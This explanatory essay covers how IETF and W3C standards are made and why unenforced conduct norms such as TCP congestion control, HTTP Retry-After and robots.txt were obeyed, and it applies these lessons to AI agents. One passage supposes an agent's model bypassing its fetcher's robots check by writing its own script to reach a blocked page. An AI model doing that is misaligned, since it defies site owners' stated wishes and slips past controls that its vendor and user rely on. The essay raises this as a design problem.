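# What IETF and W3C standards-making teaches about norms of conduct for AI agents on networks

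## What are IETF and W3C standards, and how are they made?

The internet is a collection of separately owned networks whose computers exchange data by following shared written rules called protocols. A protocol specifies what one machine may send, in what format and order, and how the other should respond. Two bodies write most of the standards behind the web. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises how data moves between machines. Its standards include TCP, which carries data reliably across the network; HTTP, which browsers use to request web pages; and the protocols for email. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises much of what happens once the data reaches a browser. Its standards include the style language CSS, the programming interfaces that web pages call, and guidelines for making pages usable by people with disabilities.

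The IETF publishes its documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Steve Crocker, a graduate student in Los Angeles, circulated RFC 1 in April 1969 under the heading "Request for Comments". It was a memo about software for the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. The series is older than the IETF, which began meeting in 1986, and its numbering has now passed 9,900. An RFC's number and wording never change, so the IETF revises an RFC by publishing a new one. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the W3C in 1994.

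Adoption of either body's standards is voluntary. Salz and Bradner (2026), in *The Internet Standards Process*, describe the internet as running on "voluntary adherence to open protocols and procedures". The W3C's name for its finished standards, Recommendations, reflects the same idea. W3C members sign a binding agreement, but under the consortium's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023) it commits them to W3C procedures and patent rules. A browser maker that helped write a Recommendation can still leave it out of its browser. Governments sometimes make a standard compulsory by citing it in law, as several have with the W3C's accessibility guidelines.

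### From Internet-Draft to RFC

The IETF is revising its rules for making standards, and the current edition dates from 1996. The working group's charter, *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, allows only "narrow updates", so the June 2026 draft by Salz and Bradner is a fair guide to both the old process and the new one.

A proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may post. It expires after six months unless its author revises it. Salz and Bradner write that a draft has no formal status and may "sink from sight". A company that announces it has submitted a standard to the IETF has often only posted a draft.

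If the idea needs a group of people to work on it, its backers can ask for a "Birds of a Feather" session, or BoF, an exploratory public discussion at an IETF meeting. Requests go to two committees: the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), made up of the directors who run the IETF's technical areas, and the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which takes a longer view and hears appeals. Under the procedure in IETF's *BoF Coordination Meetings*, the two review requests together and may provisionally approve a request, ask for more information, decline it or delete it as spam. The IESG then settles the doubtful cases at a second meeting. A topic can have at most two BoFs. Some BoFs aim to form a working group and need a draft charter, while others discuss a subject that isn't ready for one. A working group can also form without a BoF. One strand of the work on AI agents began with a less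 formal side meeting in Montreal, which drew 125 people in person and about as many online, according to IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026). Formal sessions followed later in 2026.

The next step is the charter, a short text that sets what a working group may and may not take on. The chair can rule a subject out of order by pointing to it. The group then works mostly by email, on a public list that anyone may join. When the chair thinks a document is ready, they issue a working group last call, which asks for remaining objections. Some groups fail at this stage, as the one on AI preferences did.

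A document that gets this far goes to the IESG, which announces a second last call to the whole IETF. Anyone may comment for at least two weeks, or four if the document did not come from a working group. The IESG may then approve the document, send it back or give it a different status from the one its backers wanted. Salz and Bradner say there is "no algorithmic guarantee" of approval; the IESG decides by collective judgement. An approved document becomes an RFC.

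Not every RFC is a standard. Those labeled Informational or Experimental are not, and the archive also includes status memos and some jokes. A new standard starts as a Proposed Standard. The IETF usually doesn't require a working implementation at this stage, although the IESG may ask for one if the protocol could seriously affect the network's operation. To become an Internet Standard, a specification must remain a Proposed Standard for at least six months and have at least two independent, interoperable implementations in wide use. Many protocols in daily use have never become Internet Standards.

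Another category, the Best Current Practice (BCP), also bears on conduct. A BCP records what the community thinks is the best way to do something. One reason for having BCPs, according to Salz and Bradner, is that organisations with very different goals run the internet's networks, and users get good service only if those organisations follow some common guidelines. A BCP takes effect once the IESG approves it, and the process has no later stage for checking whether operators adopted it.

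Anyone who disagrees with a working group's decision can appeal it within two months, first to the chair, then to the area director, the IESG and finally the IAB. These appeals deal with how the IETF made a document, and people can't use them to complain that someone is ignoring one.

### Rough consensus

In 1992 David Clark, an MIT computer scientist who had led much of the internet's early design, told an IETF plenary that its participants rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". "Running code" means that working software counts for more than a design on paper. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the fullest account of "rough consensus". It is a non-binding Informational RFC, and is in part a complaint that working groups had drifted into counting votes.

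Resnick gives the example of a chair who has to choose between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, and several people object. The chair asks the same about format B, and more people object. The group looks deadlocked only because the chair looked for agreement. Resnick would have the chair ask instead whether anyone *cannot live with* format A, and why. Some objectors will turn out merely to prefer something else. The rest will give reasons, which the group can examine one at a time. The group may find a reason good and change course, or it may persuade the objector. It may also accept that the flaw is real but decide that fixing it isn't worthwhile, for instance because everyone already has code that works the other way. The chair may then declare consensus even though the objector is still unhappy. The consensus is "rough" because the group must answer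 the objection but need not satisfy the person who raised it.

The number of supporters therefore doesn't determine consensus, which Resnick illustrates with two cases. In the first, a hundred people support a new protocol, but a handful point out that it will congest the network and has no mechanism for slowing down when that happens. Nobody answers them, so the issue remains open and there is no consensus. In the second, a small group of experts has already answered one member's objection, and the member recruits a hundred colleagues, some of them from sales and marketing, to write in support of it. The chair asks each of them for new information and hears nothing back. The decision stands, though the consensus is "rough in the extreme".

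The IETF also has a practical reason to avoid voting. It has no members, and so no electoral roll, which means any company could win a vote by sending more staff. In a meeting, a chair may instead ask those in favour of an option to hum, and then those against. The hums give a sense of where the room leans, but no one can count them, and Resnick insists that they should be used to start a discussion, never to end it. The method is imperfect, since some people hum louder than others and the order of the questions can sway the result.

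All this depends heavily on the chair's judgement. Resnick concedes that the IETF's older rules let the group's "dominant view" prevail, and that practice often falls short of the ideal. Resnick also welcomes compromises between engineering goals, such as speed against power consumption, but rejects compromises between people, in which two camps each drop a valid objection to get their own way. That distinction works when a question has a technical answer, but questions about rules of behaviour may not have one. If publishers and AI companies disagree about who should bear a cost, there may be no technical fact that answers either side, and a bargain between them may be the only compromise available.

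### What MUST and SHOULD mean

RFCs print certain verbs in capitals, and *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. MUST marks an absolute requirement of the specification, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets an implementer do otherwise for good reasons in particular circumstances, but only after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional. The W3C uses the same vocabulary.

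Bradner defines MUST as a requirement "of the specification". A program that breaks a MUST therefore no longer conforms to the document, but the IETF imposes no other consequence.

Bradner also lets authors use these words only when a behaviour is necessary for two programs to work together or must be limited because it could cause harm. One example of harm is excessive retransmission, where a machine keeps resending data that appears to have been lost. Bradner forbids authors from using a capitalised verb merely to impose their preferred method on other programmers.

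### The W3C's path to a Recommendation

The W3C's process is similar to the IETF's but has more formal stages and a paid staff, called the Team. Ideas often begin in a Community Group, which anyone can join without paying and whose output has no standing as a standard. If an idea attracts enough interest, the Team drafts a charter for a working group and the member organisations review it. Under process rules in force since 18 August 2025, a "charter refinement" phase comes before that review (W3C, 2025). Daoust (2025), the W3C staff member who directs its process work, explained in the talk *Process 2025* that this phase is meant to avoid the surprise of a late objection when everyone had seemed to agree.

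The working group publishes a series of Working Drafts, which need not represent agreement even within the group. When the group considers the text complete and people outside have had a proper chance to review it, the document becomes a Candidate Recommendation. The group then has to collect evidence that the design works in practice. The W3C Team asks whether each feature has been implemented, whether independent implementations work together, whether anyone other than the specification's authors has built one, and whether any are in public use. WebTransport, an interface that lets web pages exchange data with servers at low delay, reached this stage in 2026. CADE's *W3C advances WebTransport browser API towards recommendation* gives 30 October as the earliest date it could advance, to give implementers time to show that their versions work together. Once the group has the evidence and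 the members have finished their review, the W3C publishes a Recommendation. Until 2025 there was another stage between Candidate Recommendation and Recommendation, and Daoust presented its removal as a simplification.

The W3C therefore asks for running code before it grants full status, while the IETF asks for it later, as a condition of promotion. The W3C's written definition of consensus is also stricter and requires substantial support and no sustained objection from anyone. In practice, a chair who believes the group has given dissenters a fair hearing may record the dissent and move on. Chairs should prefer the proposal that provokes the weakest objections to one that a large majority likes and a few people strongly oppose. Voting is a last resort, with one vote for each organisation.

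Anyone who still objects can file a Formal Objection, even if they don't belong to a member organisation. The Team then tries to mediate. If it fails, it has up to 90 days from the filing to start forming a W3C Council, drawn from two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group. The Council upholds or overrules the objection and publishes its reasons. Objectors must make their case. W3C guidance warns that a bare claim such as "this is bad for privacy" is not enough, and that the Council should not have to look for the supporting argument. Before W3C (2023) gave these decisions to the Council, Berners-Lee made them as founding Director, a role close to that of the king Clark had told the IETF to reject.

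### Who takes part, and who pays

People take part in the IETF as individuals. Joining a mailing list or posting a draft is free. The IETF charges a registration fee for meetings but can waive it. Sponsors and the Internet Society, the non-profit organisation that houses the IETF, cover much of the meeting costs that fees don't. The time required is a greater burden than the fees. Following a working group for two or three years takes up a substantial part of a job, and the employer usually pays for that time.

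The W3C is a membership body. Organisations pay an annual fee that depends on their size and country, and each gets a seat on the Advisory Committee and can place staff in working groups. Individuals may join, though W3C has no class of membership designed for them. Groups can also bring in Invited Experts to supply knowledge or to speak for people who would otherwise be unrepresented. To help limit the influence a company can gain by sending many participants, a chair should take account of participants who share an employer, and a company and its subsidiaries count as one voter.

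Many people who are entitled to help make standards don't take part. The W3C has several hundred members, but its 2025 process rules passed the members' review with 23 votes in support (Jia, 2025). The people who do take part tend to work for firms that build browsers, networks and servers. People who run small websites and suffer from badly behaved software seldom have the time.

### Interoperability rules and conduct norms

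Bradner's two grounds for writing MUST correspond to two kinds of rule that fare very differently once a document is out in the world.

If someone breaks an *interoperability rule*, communication fails and they are harmed immediately. If they break a *conduct norm*, communication still works, but the harm falls on someone else. The wording doesn't distinguish the two, since both may appear in the same RFC with the same capitalised verbs.

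A malformed header is a clear example of the first kind. An HTTP request begins with lines of text, called headers, that describe it. In the most familiar version of the protocol, one header must name the site the client wants. If the client leaves it out, the server returns an error. The programmer sees the error on the first test run and fixes it, so nobody else has to enforce the rule.

Now suppose the request is correct but the server is overloaded. The server replies that it is temporarily unavailable and that the client should try again in two minutes. The client tries again at once, then ten times a second. Each of those messages is well formed, and the client may even get its page sooner than clients that wait. But the retries burden the server's owner and delay everybody else in the queue. Unless these people complain, the client's programmer may never learn of the problem, because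 the programmer's own tests won't show it. This is Bradner's retransmission example in another setting. It also resembles the congestion objection that Resnick uses to show why five people can outweigh a hundred. Rough consensus gives such an objection great weight while the group is writing the rule, but afterwards the rule depends on people who were never in the group choosing to follow it.

The third case is a joke with a serious point. Bellovin (2003), in *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header*, published on 1 April, took up the real complaint that firewalls, which filter traffic entering a network, have trouble telling an attack from something merely unusual. Bellovin proposed using the one spare bit in the header of each packet, the small unit in which the internet carries data, to mark the packet's intent as harmless (0) or evil (1). Attack programs MUST set the bit to 1. Firewalls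 MUST drop every incoming packet with the bit set and MUST NOT drop any without it. The section on security notes that the whole scheme depends on people setting the bit properly.

The evil bit is sound as engineering but useless in practice. The field has a definite place and two definite values, so any firewall could read it. A commit notice on the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2003) records that a developer added support for it to FreeBSD, a widely used free operating system, in the first half-hour of that same April Fools' Day. A second programmer could have brought it closer to passing the test of independent implementations that work together. The scheme fails because it relies on attackers to mark their own packets, and they have the strongest reason not to, since marked packets get thrown away. It is worse than useless for anyone who trusts it, because under Bellovin's rules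 machines are to treat unmarked packets as safe.

Many serious proposals rely on a program declaring what it is or what it intends. The evil bit is the extreme case, and most of the others are much more likely to work. A search engine's crawler, for example, benefits from giving its name because site owners who recognise it tend to let it in. The success of such a proposal depends on whether an honest answer leaves the sender better or worse off than silence or a lie.

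A conduct norm can also become an interoperability rule, for most purposes, without any change to the text of the standard. This happens when a firm that carries a large share of the world's traffic refuses to serve anyone who breaks the norm, because breaking it then makes communication fail.

### The parts of an AI agent

An ordinary web client is one program, and whoever wrote it decided how it behaves. An AI agent, a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions towards a goal, has more parts. The IETF post on agents gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for good restaurants in Shenzhen, narrows down the list and then wants the agent to book a table. The post separates the conversation between person and agent from the traffic between the agent and its tools or other agents. It says standards are needed more for that traffic, where different organisations have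 to deal with one another. It also asks how agents will find each other, how to limit what they do with a person's credentials, and how to keep a human in the loop.

To ask who could keep a rule of conduct, it helps to divide the booking into five parts.

| Part | What it does in the example | Which rules it could keep |
|---|---|---|
| User | Asks for a table, lends credentials, approves the booking | Rules about consent and spending; sees few of the individual requests |
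| Vendor | Builds and runs the AI service, sets its defaults, stores what comes back | Any rule it can build into the software, and rules about later use of the data |
| Model | Reads pages and picks the next action | Rules that need judgement, with some rate of error |
| Fetcher | Sends the requests to websites | Mechanical rules, such as waiting, giving a name or skipping a listed page |
| Origin | The restaurant's web server; answers or refuses | None on the agent's behalf; it can state a rule and refuse service |

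The fetcher is the part most like the software RFCs were written for. It is ordinary code, so if a programmer sets it to wait two minutes after an overload message, it will wait two minutes every time. But it can't detect whether a page will answer one diner's question or go into a training set, so it can't follow a rule that depends on purpose unless the vendor supplies that information. The vendor is usually the only part that can change the software and has a name and address for complaints. However, a user who runs a downloaded model on a home computer takes over the vendor's role, usually without thinking of it that way.

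The model is the hardest part of an agent to hold to a standard. Suppose the restaurant asks automated programs to keep away from its booking pages, and the fetcher checks for such requests before it visits any page. Many agents can also write and run their own programs, so if the fetcher blocks the page, the model may write a ten-line script that opens it directly, without the check. The user did not ask for that, and no engineer at the vendor planned it. The vendor could send all of the agent's traffic through a single exit that applies the check, or it could train the model to respect the restaurant's request. Bradner wrote MUST for implementers, who read a specification and write code to match. The vendor's engineers can do that for the fetcher and the exit, but nobody writes a model's choices line by line. Training only makes some choices more likely than others, so the vendor has to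 measure how often the model keeps the rule.

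## Why do programs obey HTTP and TCP rules that nobody enforces?

Browsers exchange messages every day with servers owned by people the browsers' makers have never met. This works because HTTP defines both the format and the meaning of a message, so both sides know what the client is asking for, how the origin server should treat the request, and what each may assume afterwards. Engineers call these shared meanings HTTP's semantics. According to the IETF's *Building Protocols with HTTP*, much of the protocol's value comes from these semantics because any site can use them.

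### Promises between strangers

Every HTTP request includes a method, which specifies the kind of action requested. GET requests a page, and POST sends data for the site to process, such as a completed order form. RFC 9110, the current definition of HTTP, classes GET as *safe*, meaning that the client doesn't request or expect any change on the server. The server may still write a log entry or charge an advertiser for a click, but the client didn't request that and isn't accountable for it. This definition lets crawlers, and programs that fetch pages in advance, follow links on the assumption that this does no damage. It assumes reasonable use, so it doesn't cover a program that sends a thousand GETs a second.

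A method is *idempotent* if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent because deleting a page twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but it is not safe. POST is neither safe nor idempotent. If the connection drops just after a customer submits an order, the browser can't tell whether the shop received it, and sending it again may place a second order. Clients therefore SHOULD NOT repeat such a request automatically unless they have a way to know that doing so is harmless. These definitions still shape new work. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Snell and Bishop, 2026) defines a method for sending a server a query in the body of a request, and makes it safe and idempotent so that software can repeat it after a failure.

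The origin answers with a three-digit status code, such as 200 for success, 404 for a missing page, 429 for too many requests or 503 for a temporarily unavailable service. The first digit gives the general class of response, so an old client that doesn't recognise 429 can still identify it as an error in its own request. An origin can add a Retry-After header to a 429 or 503, with a date or a number of seconds. RFC 9110 states that the client "ought to" wait that long, which is not one of Bradner's capitalised verbs.

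RFC 9111 defines Cache-Control, the HTTP header that governs stored copies. An origin server can use it to let a browser reuse a page for ten minutes, or to forbid either caches that serve many people or all caches from storing the page. The ban on all caches is a MUST NOT, yet RFC 9111 warns site owners not to rely on it for privacy, because a malicious cache may ignore it.

Clients SHOULD send their name in the User-Agent header, and robots SHOULD also send a contact address for the person running them. The name has been unreliable since the 1990s, when some sites sent their better pages only to Netscape's browser, which used the name Mozilla. Rival browsers started sending the same name to get those pages, and Chrome's User-Agent header still begins with "Mozilla/5.0".

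| Rule | What happens when a program breaks it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Status codes | The client mistakes an error for the page it wanted | Interoperability rule |
| Safe methods | The site works until some program follows every link, and then its users lose data | Conduct norm |
| Idempotent methods | The repeated request succeeds, and a customer may pay twice | Conduct norm |
| Retry-After | The client may get its page sooner, while the origin and other visitors bear the load | Conduct norm |
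| Cache-Control | An outdated copy annoys the cache's own users; a stored private page can expose someone else | Some of each |
| User-Agent | The request succeeds, sometimes better than an honest one would | Conduct norm |

### Writing down existing practice

Browsers and servers had used HTTP since 1990 when the IETF published its first RFC on the protocol, RFC 1945, in May 1996. RFC 1945 was an Informational document, and its stated purpose was to describe common usage. It reports that "the convention has been established" that GET requests only retrieve information. It also keeps the misspelled name "Referer" for the header that tells a site which page a visitor came from, because programs already spelled it that way.

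The next edition, HTTP/1.1, added features that few programs had. The IETF published it in 1997 and revised it in 1999 and 2014. The web had used HTTP for three decades before the protocol's semantics became a full Internet Standard in June 2022, when RFC 9110 replaced nine earlier RFCs (RFC Editor, 2022).

Most programs already comply with rules written this way on the day they are published. The IETF has also rewritten rules that programs ignored. Under the 1999 edition of HTTP, clients SHOULD NOT keep more than two connections open to one server. Around 2008 the main browsers raised their limit to about six, because pages had come to contain dozens of images and scripts. The 2014 edition dropped the number and only encouraged clients to be conservative about opening multiple connections.

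### Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing. It kept copies of pages on Google's servers and fetched the links on a page before the reader clicked any of them. Fetching ahead is harmless if GET is safe. Two days later, Hicks (2005) reported in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that fetching ahead had caused harm at 37signals, a Chicago software company.

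Customers of 37signals' Basecamp and Backpack services could delete things by following ordinary links, and Google's accelerator followed those links too. Search crawlers hadn't caused this trouble because they couldn't log in, but the accelerator ran on the customer's computer and sent its requests as the customer. The "Are you sure?" box on 37signals' delete links was a script that ran when someone clicked. The accelerator requested the link's address without clicking, so the box never appeared. Gruber (2005) quotes the complaint of Jason Fried, 37signals' president, that Google was "essentially clicking every link on the page".

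37signals had broken the rule as written, and Google had not. Fried admitted to Hicks that a deletion should technically sit behind a button, which would normally send a POST. *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* (Willison, 2005) defended the use of a link on the grounds that the 1999 edition of the standard said only that GET SHOULD NOT do anything but retrieve, and that Bradner's definition of SHOULD NOT allows exceptions for valid reasons. But Bradner also requires the implementer to weigh the consequences first, and a developer who uses a link because it looks tidier than a button has hardly done that. Fried argued more convincingly that many sites depart from the standards and Google had to build for the web as it was.

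Google had tried to allow for this. Marissa Mayer, its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator skipped links whose addresses contained a question mark, because Google assumed that links that perform an action usually have one. An address such as /pages/delete/42 has no question mark, so the accelerator would not skip it. Mayer said that if the assumption was wrong, Google would have to redesign the program.

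The launch also exposed careless use of Cache-Control. On up to five sites, visitors saw pages with other people's user names, because Google had stored a page made for one person and shown it to another. Mayer blamed how the sites had set their caching headers and pointed out that the visitors couldn't act as the person named, but Google stopped caching those sites anyway.

37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of working out the cause. It could do so because Google's program marked its advance requests with a header, and padawan.info's *GWA is the new net SUV* (2005) collected recipes for detecting the header and refusing those requests. The header was the sort of self-declaration that Bellovin's evil bit parodied, but it worked in this case. Google had little reason to hide it, since users lost only some speed when a site refused a request.

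When Google brought the accelerator back in a new version, the programmer Ian Bicking found it somewhat improved and noted that it skipped links with question marks. He thought it "incredibly unrealistic" to expect the owners of old, unmaintained sites to repair them because a new program had exposed the fault. New sites were easier to fix. Ruby on Rails, a programming toolkit that came out of 37signals, gave developers a simple way to make a delete link send a POST, and its documentation mentions search bots as a reason to use it. In its 2014 edition, the IETF wrote that site owners MUST disable any destructive action requested by GET.

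The standard had settled who was at fault, but the sites could ignore it for years because no program had followed their delete links. Once one did, the damage was obvious within days, and people on both sides had reason to act. Gruber also objected that even publishers who had followed every rule had to pay to serve pages that the accelerator fetched and nobody would read. He compared this to "ordering one of everything from a take-out menu". HTTP's definition of a safe request rules out an "unusual burden" but doesn't specify how much load counts as one.

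### How TCP slows down

TCP's rules are more demanding, since a sender that obeys them must sometimes send more slowly than it could. TCP splits data into packets, and the receiving computer acknowledges the ones that arrive. The *window* is the number of unacknowledged packets a sender may have in transit. In early TCP, only the receiver's memory limited the window, and senders did not adjust to how busy the network was.

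In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) describes this as the first of a series of "congestion collapses". When a network grew busy, packets waited longer in queues. Senders treated the delayed packets as lost and sent them again, which lengthened the queues further. The duplicates kept the network full, so the collapse didn't end on its own.

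Jacobson and a colleague, Mike Karels, rewrote the TCP code in Berkeley Unix, a widely copied operating system. They needed a sign of congestion that existing networks already gave, and chose packet loss. Damage in transit accounted for under 1% of packets on most paths, so a missing packet nearly always meant a full queue somewhere. The sender then adjusts its window as follows:

1. It starts with a window of one packet.
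2. Each acknowledgement adds one packet to the window, which doubles it every round trip (the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return). Jacobson calls this stage slow start.
3. When a packet goes missing, the sender records half its current window as a threshold and goes back to one packet.
4. It doubles again until it reaches the threshold.
5. From there it adds only about one packet per round trip, until the next loss.

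Suppose a sender loses a packet when its window is 16 packets. It sets the threshold at 8, drops the window to 1, and grows it through 2 and 4 to 8 in three round trips. It then needs eight more round trips to get back to 16. Later versions of TCP skip the return to one packet after an isolated loss and go straight from 16 to 8. Engineers call this pattern *additive increase, multiplicative decrease*, or AIMD. The increase is gentler than the decrease because traffic can fill a network quickly but queues take a long time to drain.

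Jacobson tested the congestion avoidance code by running four transfers at once over a link too small for all of them. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and the last got 0.5, while about a quarter of the link's capacity was wasted. With congestion avoidance, only 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats, two transfers got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5. Restraint did not slow the fastest transfer, because the transfers could now use the capacity that had been wasted.

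Some of the new code benefited a computer even if no other computer adopted it. In a test with a single transfer, the old TCP used only 35% of the bandwidth available to it, because it opened with a burst that overflowed the queue and then had to resend almost everything. Slow start more than doubled its speed. Self-interest was therefore enough reason to adopt slow start, but halving the window required concern for other users, because a sender that refused to halve would take bandwidth from those that did.

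Jacobson's congestion-control code shipped with Berkeley Unix, and manufacturers such as Sun built their own systems on Berkeley's. Most computer owners got the algorithm with their operating system, without making a decision about it. The IETF required it later, in October 1989, when it wrote in RFC 1122 that TCP implementations MUST include it.

### Nine connections against one

AIMD fixes roughly how fast a sender can go. Its window climbs from *W*/2 to *W* packets, loses one and falls back. The climb takes *W*/2 round trips and about 3*W*²/8 packets, so the share of packets lost, *p*, is about 8/(3*W*²). The average window is 3*W*/4. Putting these together gives the formula that Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, use as an upper limit for a well-behaved sender:

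rate ≈ 1.22 × packet size ÷ (round-trip time × √*p*)

If the loss rate quadruples, the sender's rate should halve. Two connections with the same packet size, round-trip time and loss rate get the same speed.

The formula applies to each connection, however, and a program can open as many as it likes. Suppose two neighbours share a 10-megabit link. One runs a program with a single connection, and the other runs a program that downloads a file in nine pieces over nine connections. Each connection gets about 1 megabit per second, so the second neighbour takes 90% of the link. The second neighbour also loses less speed when a packet is lost. Because the loss halves the speed of only one connection, the nine-connection program slows from 9 megabits per second to 8.5, while the same loss would cut the single-connection program's speed in half.

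Every one of those connections obeys TCP. If the first neighbour retaliates with nine connections, each neighbour gets 5 megabits again, as they would with one each, but the network loses more packets. With 1,500-byte packets and a round trip of a tenth of a second, the formula gives a loss rate of under 0.1% for two connections and about 7% for eighteen, though the second figure is rough because the formula is less accurate when losses are heavy. Briscoe (2007), in *opening multiple TCP connections getting popular*, reported on a product that sped up video downloads by opening ten connections. Its makers were offering it to internet providers to resell, and Briscoe observed that the providers' customers would compete with one another and "largely end up back where they started".

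Floyd and Fall warned in 1999 that internet users had no concrete incentive to limit their traffic and in some cases gained by not doing so. They thought social pressure on software makers was not enough, because the internet was no longer a small, close-knit community. Citing Robert Axelrod's work on cooperation among self-interested players, they argued that restraint would last only if selfishness brought no advantage. Internet users can't see whom they are competing with, so they can't retaliate against a cheat. Floyd and Fall therefore wanted routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, to detect and slow traffic that took more than its share.

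*Congestion Control Principles* (Floyd, 2000), a Best Current Practice, warned that competition between vendors could end in permanent congestion. If one vendor advertised a "faster TCP", rivals could respond with something more aggressive, and so on. Browsers could start the same escalation by opening more connections. In Floyd's simulation, three TCP transfers shared a link with one stream that never slowed down, and most of that stream's packets would be dropped further along the path. When the stream sent about 5% more than the link could carry, the three TCP transfers together got 3.4% of the link's capacity, and only about 12% of the capacity carried useful traffic. Floyd added that a few cheats posed little risk to the internet as a whole, but many computers cheating at once would be dangerous.

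### Why most senders held back

The spiral Floyd feared did not happen on that scale. No experiment has separated the causes of restraint, but the cases where it failed give some idea of which mattered.

The shared default probably mattered most, though it held programmers to the rule only where breaking it took work. A programmer who wants to send data asks the operating system for a connection, and congestion control comes with it. To send more aggressively over a single connection, the programmer must alter the operating system or write a substitute for TCP. Only a few groups maintain the TCP code in common use, so Floyd and Fall could write in 1999 that every conformant implementation since 1988 had kept to Jacobson's limits. Opening extra connections takes only a line or two of ordinary code, and programs did open more of them. Browsers went from two connections to six, and download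 tools to ten.

The engineers who maintained TCP could also see the breakage they had to fix, because they depended on the network that collapsed in 1986. An aggressive program can still hurt its own user by filling the household's connection and spoiling a video call in the next room. Some designers limited their programs' traffic even when no default made them do so. According to *A coment on "draft-briscoe-tsvwg-relax-fairness-00" re file-sharing*, a message to an IETF mailing list, the file-sharing program BitTorrent opened 35 to 70 connections but sent data over only three or four at a time, partly to avoid interfering with TCP's congestion control.

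Professional reputation has a more mixed record. In 2016 Google introduced BBR, a congestion-control method that estimates a path's capacity instead of waiting for losses. Researchers found that it could take more than its share from older methods, and the press picked up the story. Google's engineers cared what other network engineers thought, and the company revised BBR. The third version, BBRv3, still has trouble in some conditions. *BBRv3 in the public Internet* (Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues, 2024) found that when routers marked packets to signal congestion, a single BBRv3 transfer competing with five that used Cubic, the usual default, could take more than 99% of the bandwidth.

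Other firms may not. In *Prudentia*, Philip, Athapathu and colleagues (2024) ran a continuous public test of how popular services share a link, and found that the file-distribution service Mega left some competitors as little as 16% of their fair share. Part of the cause was that Mega moves files over several connections at once, as in the nine-connection example. The researchers later wrote that Mega had not yet fixed the problem.

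The network also relied on more than goodwill. Its capacity grew enormously, and *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control in Networks with Fairness-Enforcing Routers*, by McCullough, Raghavan and Snoeren, reports that operators were increasingly configuring routers to stop greedy senders from taking more than their share. This enforcement is close to what Floyd and Fall had asked for, and it makes TCP a less pure example of voluntary restraint than its reputation suggests.

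People also disagree about what the restraint achieved. Briscoe argued in *Flow Rate Fairness* that dividing capacity equally among connections shares out the wrong thing between the wrong parties, because it is people who pay for internet access and suffer from congestion, and a person with nine connections is still one person. On that view, the programs that opened more connections exposed a gap in the rule, which didn't specify how much a *user* could take. The objection is sound about fairness, but it doesn't apply to the other purpose of congestion control, which was to stop the network from collapsing.

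An AI agent's fetcher usually inherits congestion control from its operating system, whatever its vendor thinks of the rule. But HTTP libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to send requests, generally pass the Retry-After header to the program without acting on it, so each vendor has to write the code that makes the fetcher wait.

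## How did robots.txt become a norm with no authority behind it?

Robots.txt is a plain text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated programs should leave alone. Obeying it takes deliberate work, as obeying Retry-After does, because no operating system reads the file on a program's behalf. A crawler that never reads the file still gets the pages. Even so, most operators of large crawlers have obeyed it since the 1990s, and for most of that time no standards body had adopted the rules.

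### A proposal on a mailing list

In 1993 and 1994, some of the first web crawlers, which people called robots, spiders or wanderers, hit servers with rapid-fire requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others followed links to scripts with side effects, such as casting a vote. Google Web Accelerator had the same problem in 2005. Martijn Koster, who ran a website at the British software company Nexor, first responded by advising programmers. In *Guidelines for Robot Writers*, Koster (1993) asked them whether they really needed a new robot, since many already existed and one might have collected the data they wanted.

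In *Important* (1994), a 25 February message to the web's technical mailing list, Koster proposed a file that would tell robots which parts of a site, if any, its owner wanted them to visit. He tried to avoid a debate about whether robots were good or bad, arguing that "robots exist and will never go away". The file needed no change to servers, browsers or HTTP. Koster called it a "partial solution" and reported that the major robot writers were in favour.

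The people who had to agree on robots.txt were few enough to fit on one mailing list. By 30 June 1994, most of the robot authors on the list had settled on a text. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), which preserves it, says that no standards body backed it, that it was "not enforced by anybody", and that nobody could promise future robots would use it. Three days after the text was settled, Koster wrote in *ANNOUNCE* (1994) that most robots in operation either used the file already or would soon. Adoption was well under way before the announcement because the people who wrote the rule also ran the programs that had to follow it.

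They also scolded one another in public. In October 1994 Nick Arnett told the list that a spider gathering pages for a conference index would "hit your server fairly hard". Roy Fielding, later an editor of the HTTP standard, called this "just plain irresponsible" and wanted a pause of 15 to 30 seconds between requests. Connolly (1994), in *No Nasty Robots!*, added that the company HaL had built a spider that visited no site more than once a minute, which had taken only a few hours' work. Connolly pointed to Koster's guidelines and warned, "You will not please the net.folk if you blatantly disregard them."

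Koster also kept a public list of active robots, and wrote in *Robots in the Web* (1995) that it put "a certain community pressure" on their behaviour. That pressure had limits, as a robot crashed Koster's server with 170 requests in a row the same week the paper was written.

Koster worried more about robots that people ran on their own computers, just for themselves, than about search engines. A search engine's robot collects a page once for thousands of people, whereas personal robots repeat the visit for every user. Koster compared a personal robot to someone who wants a book and walks into every shop in the area instead of consulting the Yellow Pages. Koster thought programmers should not distribute such robots to the public, and persuaded at least some to cancel releases. The 1994 text has no separate rule for personal robots. An AI agent that fetches pages to answer one person's question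 has much in common with them.

### Twenty-five years without a standard

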